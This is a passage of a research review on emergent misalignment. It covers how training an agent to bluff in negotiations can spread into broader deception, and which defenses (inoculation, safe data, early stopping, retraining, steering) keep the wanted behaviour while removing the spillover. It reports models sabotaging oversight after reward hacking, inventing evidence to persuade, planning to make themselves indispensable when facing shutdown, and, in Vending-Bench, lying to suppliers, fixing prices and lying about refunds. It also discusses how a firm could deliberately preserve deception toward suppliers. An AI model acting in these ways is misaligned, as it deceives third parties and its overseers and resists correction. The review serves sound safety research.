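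Separation was still possible in the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but it took more data. Persona vectors reduced the retention of bad legal advice to 0.03. Inoculation became much more effective against spillover, cutting it by 89% for legal advice, but its retention fell to 0.47. The 5% dose of selected data cut spillover by 90% for legal advice but only 78% for medical advice. A 50% dose cut it by at least 96% on every topic, with a retention of 0.81 for security advice and at least 0.92 for the other three.

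These figures come from small models and mostly from single training runs. The paper lists the legal result for a λ of 0.1 twice, once as 2.21% and 8.73% and once as 2.96% and 9.20%, which gives some idea of the noise. A retention of 1.08 is probably noise too. The researchers also chose the strength of each defense using the same four topics on which they then compared the defenses.

A more serious concern is that the eight general questions are a poor test for deception. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares them with a much longer set of tests on 104 fine-tuned models. Scores on the eight questions tracked overall misalignment well but explained only 28% of the variation in deception. Training on one set of misaligned mathematics answers produced a score of zero on the eight questions but a clear rise in deception. So a defense might cut measured spillover by 97% and still leave the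 agent misleading its own user, which is the spillover a manufacturer would most want to remove.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, used a broader test and a much more capable model. They trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art and music, which is harmless but causes broad misalignment. Their tests included scenarios in which the model could disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. Mixing in answers to questions about the model's own nature prevented misalignment better than either ordinary safe data or inoculation did. When they combined these answers with inoculation, the model acquired the unpopular tastes with negligible misalignment. However, this required extra data equal to half the original training set, and an unpopular taste in music is easier to distinguish from malice than bluffing is.

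### Defenses under reinforcement learning

The purchasing agent learned from rewards for low prices, so results from fine-tuning on fixed examples may not apply to it. In a small test, Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve school mathematics problems, to see which defenses hinder learning. Their figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Correct answers |
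|---|---|
| None | 66.33% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 90.66% |
| With persona vector, α = 1 | 66.00% |
| With persona vector, α = 5 | 38.33% |
| With KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 87.66% |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.00% |
| With 5% safe data | 91.30% |

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the persona vector stopped the model from learning at low strength and left it worse than before training at the strength used in the main experiments. The model has to produce good attempts before reinforcement learning can reinforce them, and the added malice probably made its attempts worse. A developer that trains negotiators this way would need a different defense, and the model could still learn with either inoculation or safe data. But mathematics is a harmless task, so the experiment doesn't show whether these two defenses prevent spillover when the reward itself encourages misconduct.

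*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) is a study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The researchers let a model learn to cheat the program that graded its work on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses to train its own products. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to sabotage oversight and cooperate with malicious users, although the training rewarded neither.

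The researchers then repeated the training, changing only the prompt, which now presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90%. The likely reason is the one Betley and colleagues gave for their classroom control. A well-behaved assistant might exploit a grader with permission, but wouldn't do so against the trainer's wishes.

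Tagade and colleagues note that inoculation is already in use for frontier models. Developers use it to limit the damage from cheating they have failed to prevent, but a company that wants the misconduct could use the same technique. It could tell the purchasing agent during training that bluffing suppliers is an accepted part of the exercise. It could also keep that instruction in place whenever the agent negotiates and remove it for other work. It would then matter less if the agent kept little of the trained behavior without the instruction, as the 32-billion-parameter model did with legal advice. The separation would still be imperfect, because 10 to 25% of the misalignment remained in Anthropic's study, and both inoculation and mixed-in data can leave misbehavior that returns under particular prompts.

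### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein tested a method that needs no extra data or special prompt. They saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was not significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code. Seven training runs ended in broad misalignment. In five of them, that copy already had at least 90% of the coding behavior. In the other two, it had 87% and 75%. The 75% came from Qwen3-235B, a large open model that reached 96.6% before misalignment appeared in a second run, so the result depends partly on chance.

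OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide copies of the model from the middle of training, so for GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. A single attempt kept 97.7% of the target behavior and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who failed to find a better-aligned model that fitted the training examples just as well, because stopping early means accepting a slightly worse fit. A deployer that cares more about results than fit loses little by stopping early. However, a model described as "not significantly less aligned" may still misbehave slightly more, because 720 test answers per model were too few to detect a small increase.

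Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on this advice became broadly misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and no run produced a safe copy that had learned 90% of it. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to similarity between the training data and their test questions, which concern harm and human safety and are much closer to reckless medical advice than to insecure code.

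Similarly, in most of the insecure-code runs where the model became less truthful, the change came late and was avoidable. But in two runs the model became untruthful while learning the task or before. The last truthful copies had learned 5.9% of the task in one run and nothing in the other. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that such a model first learns something general, such as being deceptive, and writes insecure code as a special case of it. An agent trained to invent rival quotes could easily learn in the same way, because a general habit of deceiving is a simple way to produce them.

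In the Kaczér experiments, selected safe data kept all of the wanted behavior and removed 93% of the spillover, so the failure on medical advice does not prove that the two are inseparable. But those experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from medical training rose steeply with model size (a correlation of 0.90), and nobody has tried the selected data on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

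### When the target behavior is itself deception or control

Most of the target behaviors in these experiments are forms of bad help, such as insecure code or harmful advice. They already involve some deception, since the assistant hides the flaw from the person it is helping. The purchasing agent instead deceives one party to benefit another. Its maker wants it to lie to suppliers and tell the manufacturer the truth, so the model has to change its behavior based on whom it is addressing rather than on the topic.

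There are reasons to expect this to be harder. Spillover is stronger on prompts that resemble the training data, and a progress report about a negotiation resembles the negotiation more than a question about ruling the world does. Deception also spreads when other traits do not. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures each trait by how much of the available room it fills, where r is the rate of the behavior:

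Δ = (r after − r before) / (1 − r before)

For Gemma-4-31B, one of the two newest models in the comparison, the average increase across eight kinds of misconduct was only 0.079, but deception rose by 0.425. Part of this difference arises because all the models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of the deception questions, so a modest rise is a large share of the increase that was still possible.

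The other new model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any trait, including deception. This may be because the fine-tuning method reached fewer parts of this model, which has an unusual design, than of the others. If the cause was instead better safety training, the result would be good news for deployers.

An independent researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of Machiavellian workplace advice, after filtering out examples with openly malicious intent. The researcher then tested the model in five areas: organizational planning, running an online gaming guild, oversight and shutdown, competition, and the allocation of scarce resources. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 100 for covert power-seeking and, separately, for overt misalignment.

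The model's average scores were 54.43 for power-seeking and 46.35 for misalignment, a difference of only eight points. The gap widens to 56.5 against 44.8 without resource allocation, where misalignment scored higher than power-seeking. The researcher concluded that the model sought power broadly while its overt misalignment remained relatively low, which would mean a company could train an agent to seek advantage without making it malicious. But a misalignment score near 45 is hard to call low, especially since the researcher describes the original model as low on both measures.

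Some of the separation between power-seeking and misalignment also comes from how they were defined. The researcher counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it merely pursued influence. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model proposed education reform, a basic income, and a world government with itself as final arbiter. That answer showed power-seeking but little misalignment. For a deployer, it matters more that the power-seeking itself spread beyond the office politics in the training data. When the model faced a possible shutdown, it proposed recruiting allies and making itself look indispensable. A company that wanted a good office strategist would consider that spillover, regardless of the misalignment score. The experiment tested no defense, so it did not measure how much of the wanted behavior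 one would preserve.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come closest to a direct test. They built a persuasion game from 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small model plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence that the other side cannot see. A larger model plays the juror and states after each of three rounds how likely it is to convict. The reward is essentially the change in that probability:

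r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f

Here μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and f rewards the correct answer format. The evidence list is fixed, so Wei and colleagues could count every claim that had no basis in it.

Against a juror who began at 10%, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The habit of inventing claims carried over to two games the models had not trained on, in which they played a seller persuading someone to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. In those games, the 8-billion-parameter model's invented claims more than doubled.

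Instructions did not prevent this. Wei and colleagues gave the models a list of permitted and forbidden tactics, and in some cases also fine-tuned them on clean examples first. Both steps reduced misconduct at the start, but the models soon returned to it under reinforcement learning, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that the tactic was forbidden. A direct penalty worked better. It subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of 11 tactics that the prosecutor used, such as false information, threats or posing as an official:

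r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f − 0.3 · (number of forbidden tactics used)

The average number of forbidden tactics fell by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. Most of the reduction came from coercive tactics, while distortion of facts was harder to remove. But persuasion improved by only 27.3% and 26.0%. Given starting points of 0.49 and 0.37, the penalized models achieved roughly 36% and 20% of the gain from unrestricted training. Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, raised those shares to around 41% and 37%. These are rough estimates because the penalized models had a different prompt and may have started from a different level.

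This loss is much greater than Hackenburg and colleagues' study of British voters would suggest, since false claims seemed to add little there. The difference may arise because the juror was a language model that could not check the evidence, and language models may be more gullible than people. But a supplier is like the juror in one respect, since it cannot see whether a rival quote exists. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's opinion, so longer or better training might recover more of the loss.

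The penalty discouraged deception and coercion throughout the game, but the maker of the purchasing agent would want to discourage them only in the agent's other work. The result therefore indicates what the manufacturer might lose from even a partial repair that treated suppliers and staff alike.

Another finding suggests why that distinction could be difficult. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing the same set of inventions, and they made more mistakes when asked in the role of prosecutor. Some of the fabrication was therefore error rather than calculated lying. A purchasing agent with this problem might invent a rival quote, fail to recognize it as invented, and include it in a report to the finance department, deceiving the manufacturer without trying to.

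Extra training taught the models to identify invented claims almost perfectly, but this alone left them using forbidden tactics about as often as before. Even if the purchasing agent kept lying, the ability to tell which quotes are real might still be useful, because the agent could at least leave the false ones out of its reports.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can learn to deceive one party and stay honest with another. In a simple experiment, a developer would reward a negotiating agent for low prices until it regularly invented quotes, then have it report each negotiation to its own user. The developer would repeat the training with selected safe data that included honest reports. Comparing the rates of invented quotes would show how much of the wanted behavior remained, and comparing the rates of false reports would show how much the safe data reduced deception of the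 user. A company that already sells negotiating agents has the model, training setup and transcripts it would need.

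## Repairing a model after spillover has been found

A software company that discovers spillover after its purchasing agent is on sale has fewer options than one that is still planning the training. If it saved copies of the model during training, it can return to an earlier one. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments, an earlier copy usually kept most of the target behavior. If the company saved no copies, it can train the model further on examples of good conduct, or adjust the activations while the model runs without changing its parameters. Both methods remove much of the misbehavior that standard tests detect, but they remove less when a prompt resembles the original training data. Few researchers have measured how much of the target behavior survives either method.

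### The features behind emergent misalignment

The most encouraging results come from OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's activations for the cause of the spread. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and people can often tell what it represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

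The researchers recorded the activations while GPT-4o answered 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. For each feature j they calculated

Δⱼ = mean activation of j after fine-tuning − mean activation of j before

and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. A feature can become more active without causing anything, so they added each of the 1,000 to the original model's activations and looked for misaligned answers. They took the 40 most effective features and tuned the strength of each, allowing no more than 10% of answers to become incoherent. From these they chose ten that most strongly caused misalignment in the original model and suppressed it in the fine-tuned ones.

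The strongest of the ten features responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens the imitation, because a malicious or sarcastic character is likely to give bad answers, and the model adopts the character's other habits as well.

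Subtracting the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code but reduced it less in one trained on bad legal information, according to OpenAI's plain-language account of the research, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Six months later, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described a more effective feature, which is most active at the start of the assistant's reply and becomes less active during training on bad advice. Restoring its activity brought misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model the company tested.

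The toxic persona feature could also serve as a warning sign. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which also gave no misaligned answers to those questions. But reading or changing activations requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer that fine-tunes a closed model through a developer's online service would need the developer's help.

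### Retraining on good examples

Retraining is simpler. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after it had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, so the good examples don't have to be on the same subject as the bad ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) supports this with three open models, each tested on 144 combinations of misaligned and corrective training data. Misalignment was low after training on most of the corrective datasets, whether or not they resembled the data that had caused the problem.

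The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misbehavior that Wang and colleagues measured declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps, or about 720 examples. The main test is also lenient for a dominance-oriented product. By design, it does not count merely wanting more power as misalignment, so an agent that politely and legally kept seeking leverage over everyone it dealt with could pass.

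*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) used a much harder test. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, and then on the same number of correct answers to the same kind of question. The test used 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. The model answered each prompt ten times, and only the most harmful answer counted. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness was 0.07 before any fine-tuning.

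| Training data | After bad examples | After repair | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.24 | 47% |

The averages combine models with very different results. The full-size trivia model fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smallest code model did not improve, going from 0.21 to 0.23. A deployer with a large model can hope for more from this repair than one that chose a small model to save money.

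The trivia models' self-reports also understated how harmful they were. After the repair, their average self-assessment was 0.14 and their stated preference for harmful options was 0.09, compared with a measured harmfulness of 0.43. The scales are not strictly comparable, but a deployer that checked the repair by asking the model about itself would probably get an overly favorable answer.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It compares several fine-tuning methods for repairing unsafe models and finds that most had limited effect. The best was generally direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. One repair lowered the average general usefulness score of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, from 77.52 to 55.78, whereas Google's Gemma 2 stayed about as useful as before. A deployer that repairs a model may therefore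 lose ordinary competence as well as aggression.

### Whether a quick repair lasts

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how much the fast repairs show. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Every 25 training steps, they asked the model the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment, 50 times each.

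A deployer can't count on a short course of safe examples to protect a model from later misalignment. When Rao and colleagues tried this, repair at first looked even easier than it had at OpenAI. Misalignment dropped sharply within 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned when the researchers tried to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

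Rao and colleagues conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears once answer length is controlled, but their detailed results support a narrower claim. With answers matched for length, the model could still be misaligned and realigned repeatedly, so repair remained possible. The clearest change was that the model no longer seemed protected against a relapse. The study also covers only one model and mainly one subject, so it doesn't overturn the results for GPT-4o, where secure and insecure code were probably closer in length than the two kinds of financial advice.

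The relapse matters more for a product than for a laboratory model. A company that sells negotiating agents has good reason to keep training them on recent negotiations, and the spillover could return each time it rewards them for low prices. The company would then have to repair and test the agents again after every update.

### Steering a model toward honesty

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, so it doesn't require new training. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model from Meta, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). To find a direction for honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw, and the affected user now asked about it. The model answered each one twice, once when instructed to report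 truthfully and once when instructed to deflect. The researchers then looked for the direction that best separated the activations from the two sets of answers.

Earlier methods add the same amount of honesty to every word fragment, which can make the text repetitive or incoherent. Herbster and colleagues correct only the fragments that fall on the dishonest side. If v is the honesty direction, ρ is the position of the activation h along it, and m is the boundary between honest and dishonest, they change h only when ρ is below m, in one of two ways:

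target method: h′ = h + (s − ρ) · v

mirror method: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ) · v

The target method moves the activation to a fixed honest position s. The mirror method moves it across the boundary by an amount that depends on how far it was on the wrong side, and α sets the strength.

These scenarios resemble the spillover a manufacturer would fear most, in which an agent hides a failed deal from its own user. On 112 new scenarios, the model scored 93 out of 100 for honesty when told to be truthful and 24 when told to deflect. With the instruction to deflect still in place, steering raised the score from 24 to 77 with the target method and to 62 with the mirror method.

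The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Steering reduced them to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method, so more than half of the misbehavior remained. Honesty recovered much better. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the model's score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after fine-tuning. Steering raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method, well above the original score. The difference between the two results makes sense, because an adviser can sincerely recommend a reckless investment.

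Herbster and colleagues extracted the honesty direction before the bad fine-tuning, and it still worked afterward. A deployer could likewise extract one from its starting model before training any aggression into it. But honesty steering with the target method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 82.2 to 65.8, while the mirror method lowered it only to 78.9.

A deployer can also switch steering on and off, which further training does not allow. The software company could steer the agent toward honesty only when the agent writes to the manufacturer's finance department, and not when it writes to suppliers. Nobody has tried this with a negotiating agent. If it worked, the company would keep all of the target behavior, and the agent would treat suppliers no better than before.

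### Misbehavior that returns in the trained setting

Most of these tests use questions that look nothing like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues also tested questions that resemble it. They gave models trained on insecure code the usual eight questions, first unchanged and then with an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. The rest of each question stayed the same, so a model might be explaining how to make money quickly, but in a Python string. The instruction is harmless, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when it was added.

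They applied this test to models trained on insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations together, and to models trained on the insecure code first and the conversations afterward. A deployer that has already trained its product can use only the second approach. The table also includes models trained on the classroom version of the data.

| Training | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
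|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | GPT-4o | Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | GPT-4o | Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
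| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Classroom wording | Near zero | 7.1% |
| | GPT-4o | Classroom wording | Near zero | 0.3% |

After mixed training in which one example in five contained insecure code, GPT-4o showed almost no misbehavior on the standard test but misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers when the cue was present. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment that appeared with the cue. Other programming cues also worked, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though that one had a weaker effect. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model from China, behaved in the same way. When Dubiński and colleagues trained it on bad security advice instead of code, a request to explain things to a complete beginner triggered the misbehavior.

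A simpler experiment shows how narrow the condition can be. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. On a standard test that didn't mention the sea, the model was as truthful as the original, so a general check would have missed the problem.

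Dubiński and colleagues explain this by saying that a model can learn to behave worse in general or only when certain cues are present, and that either change helps it reproduce the bad examples. Good conversations about other subjects counteract the general change, but they do little to remove the conditional one because they lack the cues, such as fish recipes or Python templates. Selected safe data, the most successful defense in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, also mixes good examples into the training set. Dubiński and colleagues did not test data selected in that way, and its strong results come from tests without such cues.

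Training on good conversations afterward worked far better than mixing. After 10,000 of them, about one in 240 answers with the cue was misaligned, and those answers came from only two of the eight questions. The rate was still about ten times higher than without the cue. The same pattern appeared with a different collection of good conversations and in DeepSeek-V3.1. But 10,000 is more than 80 times the number of examples that seemed sufficient at OpenAI, so a deployer that stopped once the standard test no longer found misalignment would be stopping much too early.

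Anthropic's study of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks suggests that safety training can leave more misalignment in agents than in chatbots. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account of the study, training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks, as a purchasing agent does.

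### When the permission becomes the trigger

Inoculation prompting has a related weakness, because the instruction that permits bad behavior during training can later bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under an instruction describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. The model then behaved well when given no instruction. With other instructions, up to 31% of its answers were misaligned. Some harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI," also triggered misaligned answers, but they had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

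Another experiment used 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, marked by a distinctive format and hidden among about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. The researchers then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this nearly eliminated the behavior when the test omitted the prompt, but the rate rose to almost 100% when the test included it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behavior in many cases. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases triggered it. Because the range of triggers depended on the prompt's wording, a deployer could not easily predict which phrases to avoid.

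One of two changes that reduced the problem was training the model on answers it had written itself, which researchers call on-policy training. Dubiński and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly and then trained it on those answers. When they later repeated the instruction and asked the eight general questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Instructions that were only similar to the original no longer had any effect. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

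The other change was to include the reasoning behind each answer in the training data. After training on answers written without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the original instruction. The rate was 6.3% when the model that wrote the answers had reasoned first but the researchers removed its reasoning, and 3.1% when they left it in. The reasoning probably helps because it supplies an innocent motive, such as the user wanting a wrong answer as part of a game.

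Both findings are moderately good news for a company that trains its agent by reinforcement learning, because such an agent learns from its own attempts and often reasons before acting. The findings may also partly explain why inoculation worked well in Anthropic's experiments. Dubiński and colleagues add that cheating on a test may be easier to excuse than writing insecure code or imitating Hitler, because it is less closely associated with malice. They did not test reinforcement learning.

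### A product that always meets its trigger

Nobody has repeated these experiments with a negotiating agent, so applying their results to such a product is an inference. A general chatbot that is still partly misaligned after training on insecure code may seldom receive a prompt that triggers the bad behavior. A purchasing agent receives messages from suppliers all day, and they all resemble its training data, so its normal work supplies the trigger that a tester would have to guess.

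The software company could therefore retrain the agent on ordinary helpful conversations, obtain a clean score on general questions, and sell a product that treats suppliers as it did before. The agent would still invent quotes, which the company wants. Misconduct that nobody trained might also remain, because when a cue was present, the models in these experiments not only repeated the trained behavior but also gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived people on unrelated subjects. An agent with the same problem might threaten a supplier, or treat a customer's refund request as another negotiation to win. If the company had used inoculation and kept the permitting instruction in place during negotiations, that instruction would act as the cue.

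These repairs do lower the rate of misbehavior, both with the cue and without it. Dubiński and colleagues agree, and say that they may still help developers who know the repairs' limits. A remaining rate of 0.41% is small and would be a good result for many products. The deployer also knows what it trained the model on, so it can easily put the standard questions into the middle of a simulated negotiation. A supplier or regulator without access to the training data would find that test harder to design.

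Remaining spillover is harder to remove than to find. The natural remedy is to add good examples from the setting where the model was trained, as Wang and colleagues did when they used secure code to repair a model trained on insecure code. For the purchasing agent, those would be examples of honest bargaining, which would train away the bluffing that the buyer pays for. Examples of honest reports written after a hard negotiation might avoid this conflict. They would correct how the agent treats its user without changing how it treats suppliers, but they would do little for anyone else.

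### How much of the target behavior survives

Most of these studies did not test whether the repair weakened the target behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues did not measure how often their repaired models still gave wrong trivia answers, and Rao and colleagues did not measure how much reckless financial advice remained. Dubiński and colleagues measured the spread under many conditions but not how often the repaired models still wrote insecure code. Researchers who regard the trained behavior as a defect have little reason to check that it has survived.

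*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines a model trained to be a reckless financial adviser, which stayed in character in 90.2% of its answers to financial questions. The researchers tried several ways of removing the internal structure associated with misalignment, and decided beforehand that a successful method had to keep that rate within five percentage points of the original. No method substantially improved the model's general conduct while preserving the reckless advice. One kept the rate at 81.9% but left the broad misalignment intact. The researchers suggest that reckless advice is itself part of the broader disposition, so a method that removes what the two share must weaken both.

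This is the best evidence so far that repairing a model also removes what the deployer wants to keep, but it covers only one behavior and one family of methods. Kaczér and colleagues kept nearly all of a similar behavior, bad legal advice, by adding selected safe data during training. The two results are compatible if a model can learn to separate the wanted behavior from the unwanted during training, but editing cannot easily separate them afterward. In that case, a deployer that waits until customers complain will face a worse choice than one that deals with the problem during training.

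Herbster and colleagues measured how steering a model toward honesty affects its success in a contest that rewards deception, though they did not measure how much reckless advice survived steering. They had language models play *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors win by lying to the rest of the crew. Impostors won 51% of games without steering, 5% with the target method and 20% with the mirror method. If the share of games won stands in for the target behavior, retention is about 0.10 with the target method and 0.39 with the mirror method. The higher figure is the better guide, because the target method also made the model worse at tests of knowledge, which may explain some of its losses. A purchasing agent would lose less from steering than an impostor, since it can also win concessions by preparing well or by having other suppliers to turn to.

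Wang and colleagues partly measured the effect of retraining. After retraining, the model given secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one given health advice. They suggest that good examples from the same field undo the original training, while good examples from another field mainly stop its effects from spreading. Consistent with this, the toxic persona feature became less active after retraining on health advice but did not return to its original level.

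A deployer that wants to keep its target behavior would therefore do best to retrain the agent on good examples from an unrelated field, because that repair is the most likely to leave the way it negotiates unchanged.

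## Claude models in a simulated business: conduct and earnings

Most of the laboratory studies did not measure what a repair would cost a deployer. Tests of Anthropic's Claude models in a simulated business come closer, because they record how much money a model made and how it treated suppliers, customers and rivals. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, behaved better in these tests than the previous model and earned much less. Anthropic had dropped part of the previous model's training after finding that it contributed to dishonesty. This is a public example of a developer accepting a lower score along with better conduct. However, two later Claude models again lied to suppliers and fixed prices.

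### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, keeps the machine stocked and sets prices. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a description by the independent research group Epoch AI, it must also handle hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end, and the published score is an average of five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times the best result described here. A model could therefore gain far more from ordinary competence than any has yet gained by any means.

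The instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance. The score has no term for honesty, and neither did the formula Liu and colleagues used to train their haggling buyer. But Vending-Bench tests models without training them, so any misconduct comes from the developer's training, the instructions or both.

Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which several models run vending machines at the same location and can message and trade with each other. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option. *Andon Labs*, by hugobowne, quotes the prompt from the Arena tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful Anthropic model. The prompt included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. Few real companies would give a purchasing agent such a threat, though many would tell it to get the lowest price.

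### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a Vending-Bench record with an average balance of $8,017, beating the previous record of $5,478, set by Google's Gemini 3. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model got a price cut of about 40% after falsely telling a supplier that it bought from no one else. It also fixed prices with its competitors and avoided paying refunds. The news site Futurism reports that the model also steered rivals toward expensive suppliers.

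Much of Opus 4.6's success came from methods an honest agent could also have used. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, thezvi quotes Andon Labs crediting the model's negotiating, pricing and network of good suppliers. Opus 4.6 checked its notes to see which suppliers had served it well, and it found quirks in how the simulation generates sales. The record therefore does not show how much the deception added to its earnings.

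Opus 4.7 earned more, averaging $10,937 at its better setting. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview together, reporting that all three engaged in practices such as forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds, and using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. These practices harmed suppliers, customers and rivals, not the owner of the machine.

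### What Anthropic took out of Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains the change. The training of Opus 4.7 had included work on business skills and on resisting hostile agents. Anthropic discovered that this work "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8. This was a blunt fix for the spillover, because the same training had also produced the business skills it targeted.

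Anthropic describes the discovery as part of its routine monitoring of how training affects alignment. Outside testing may have helped, since Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs wrote in a post collected by Backlist that Andon's findings had played a small part.

Andon Labs found no case in which Opus 4.8 engaged in the deceptive or power-seeking behavior of the earlier models. It still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

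Its earnings fell at both of the settings that Anthropic tried. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| | Max effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |
| Opus 4.8 as a share of Opus 4.7 | 27% | 73% |

A user would presumably choose whichever setting works best. On that basis, Opus 4.8's balance was $5,787, about 53% of its predecessor's $10,937. This percentage compares money rather than how often the models bargain hard, so it is not strictly a measure of retention, but it is closer to what a buyer cares about.

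### How much of the loss came from honesty

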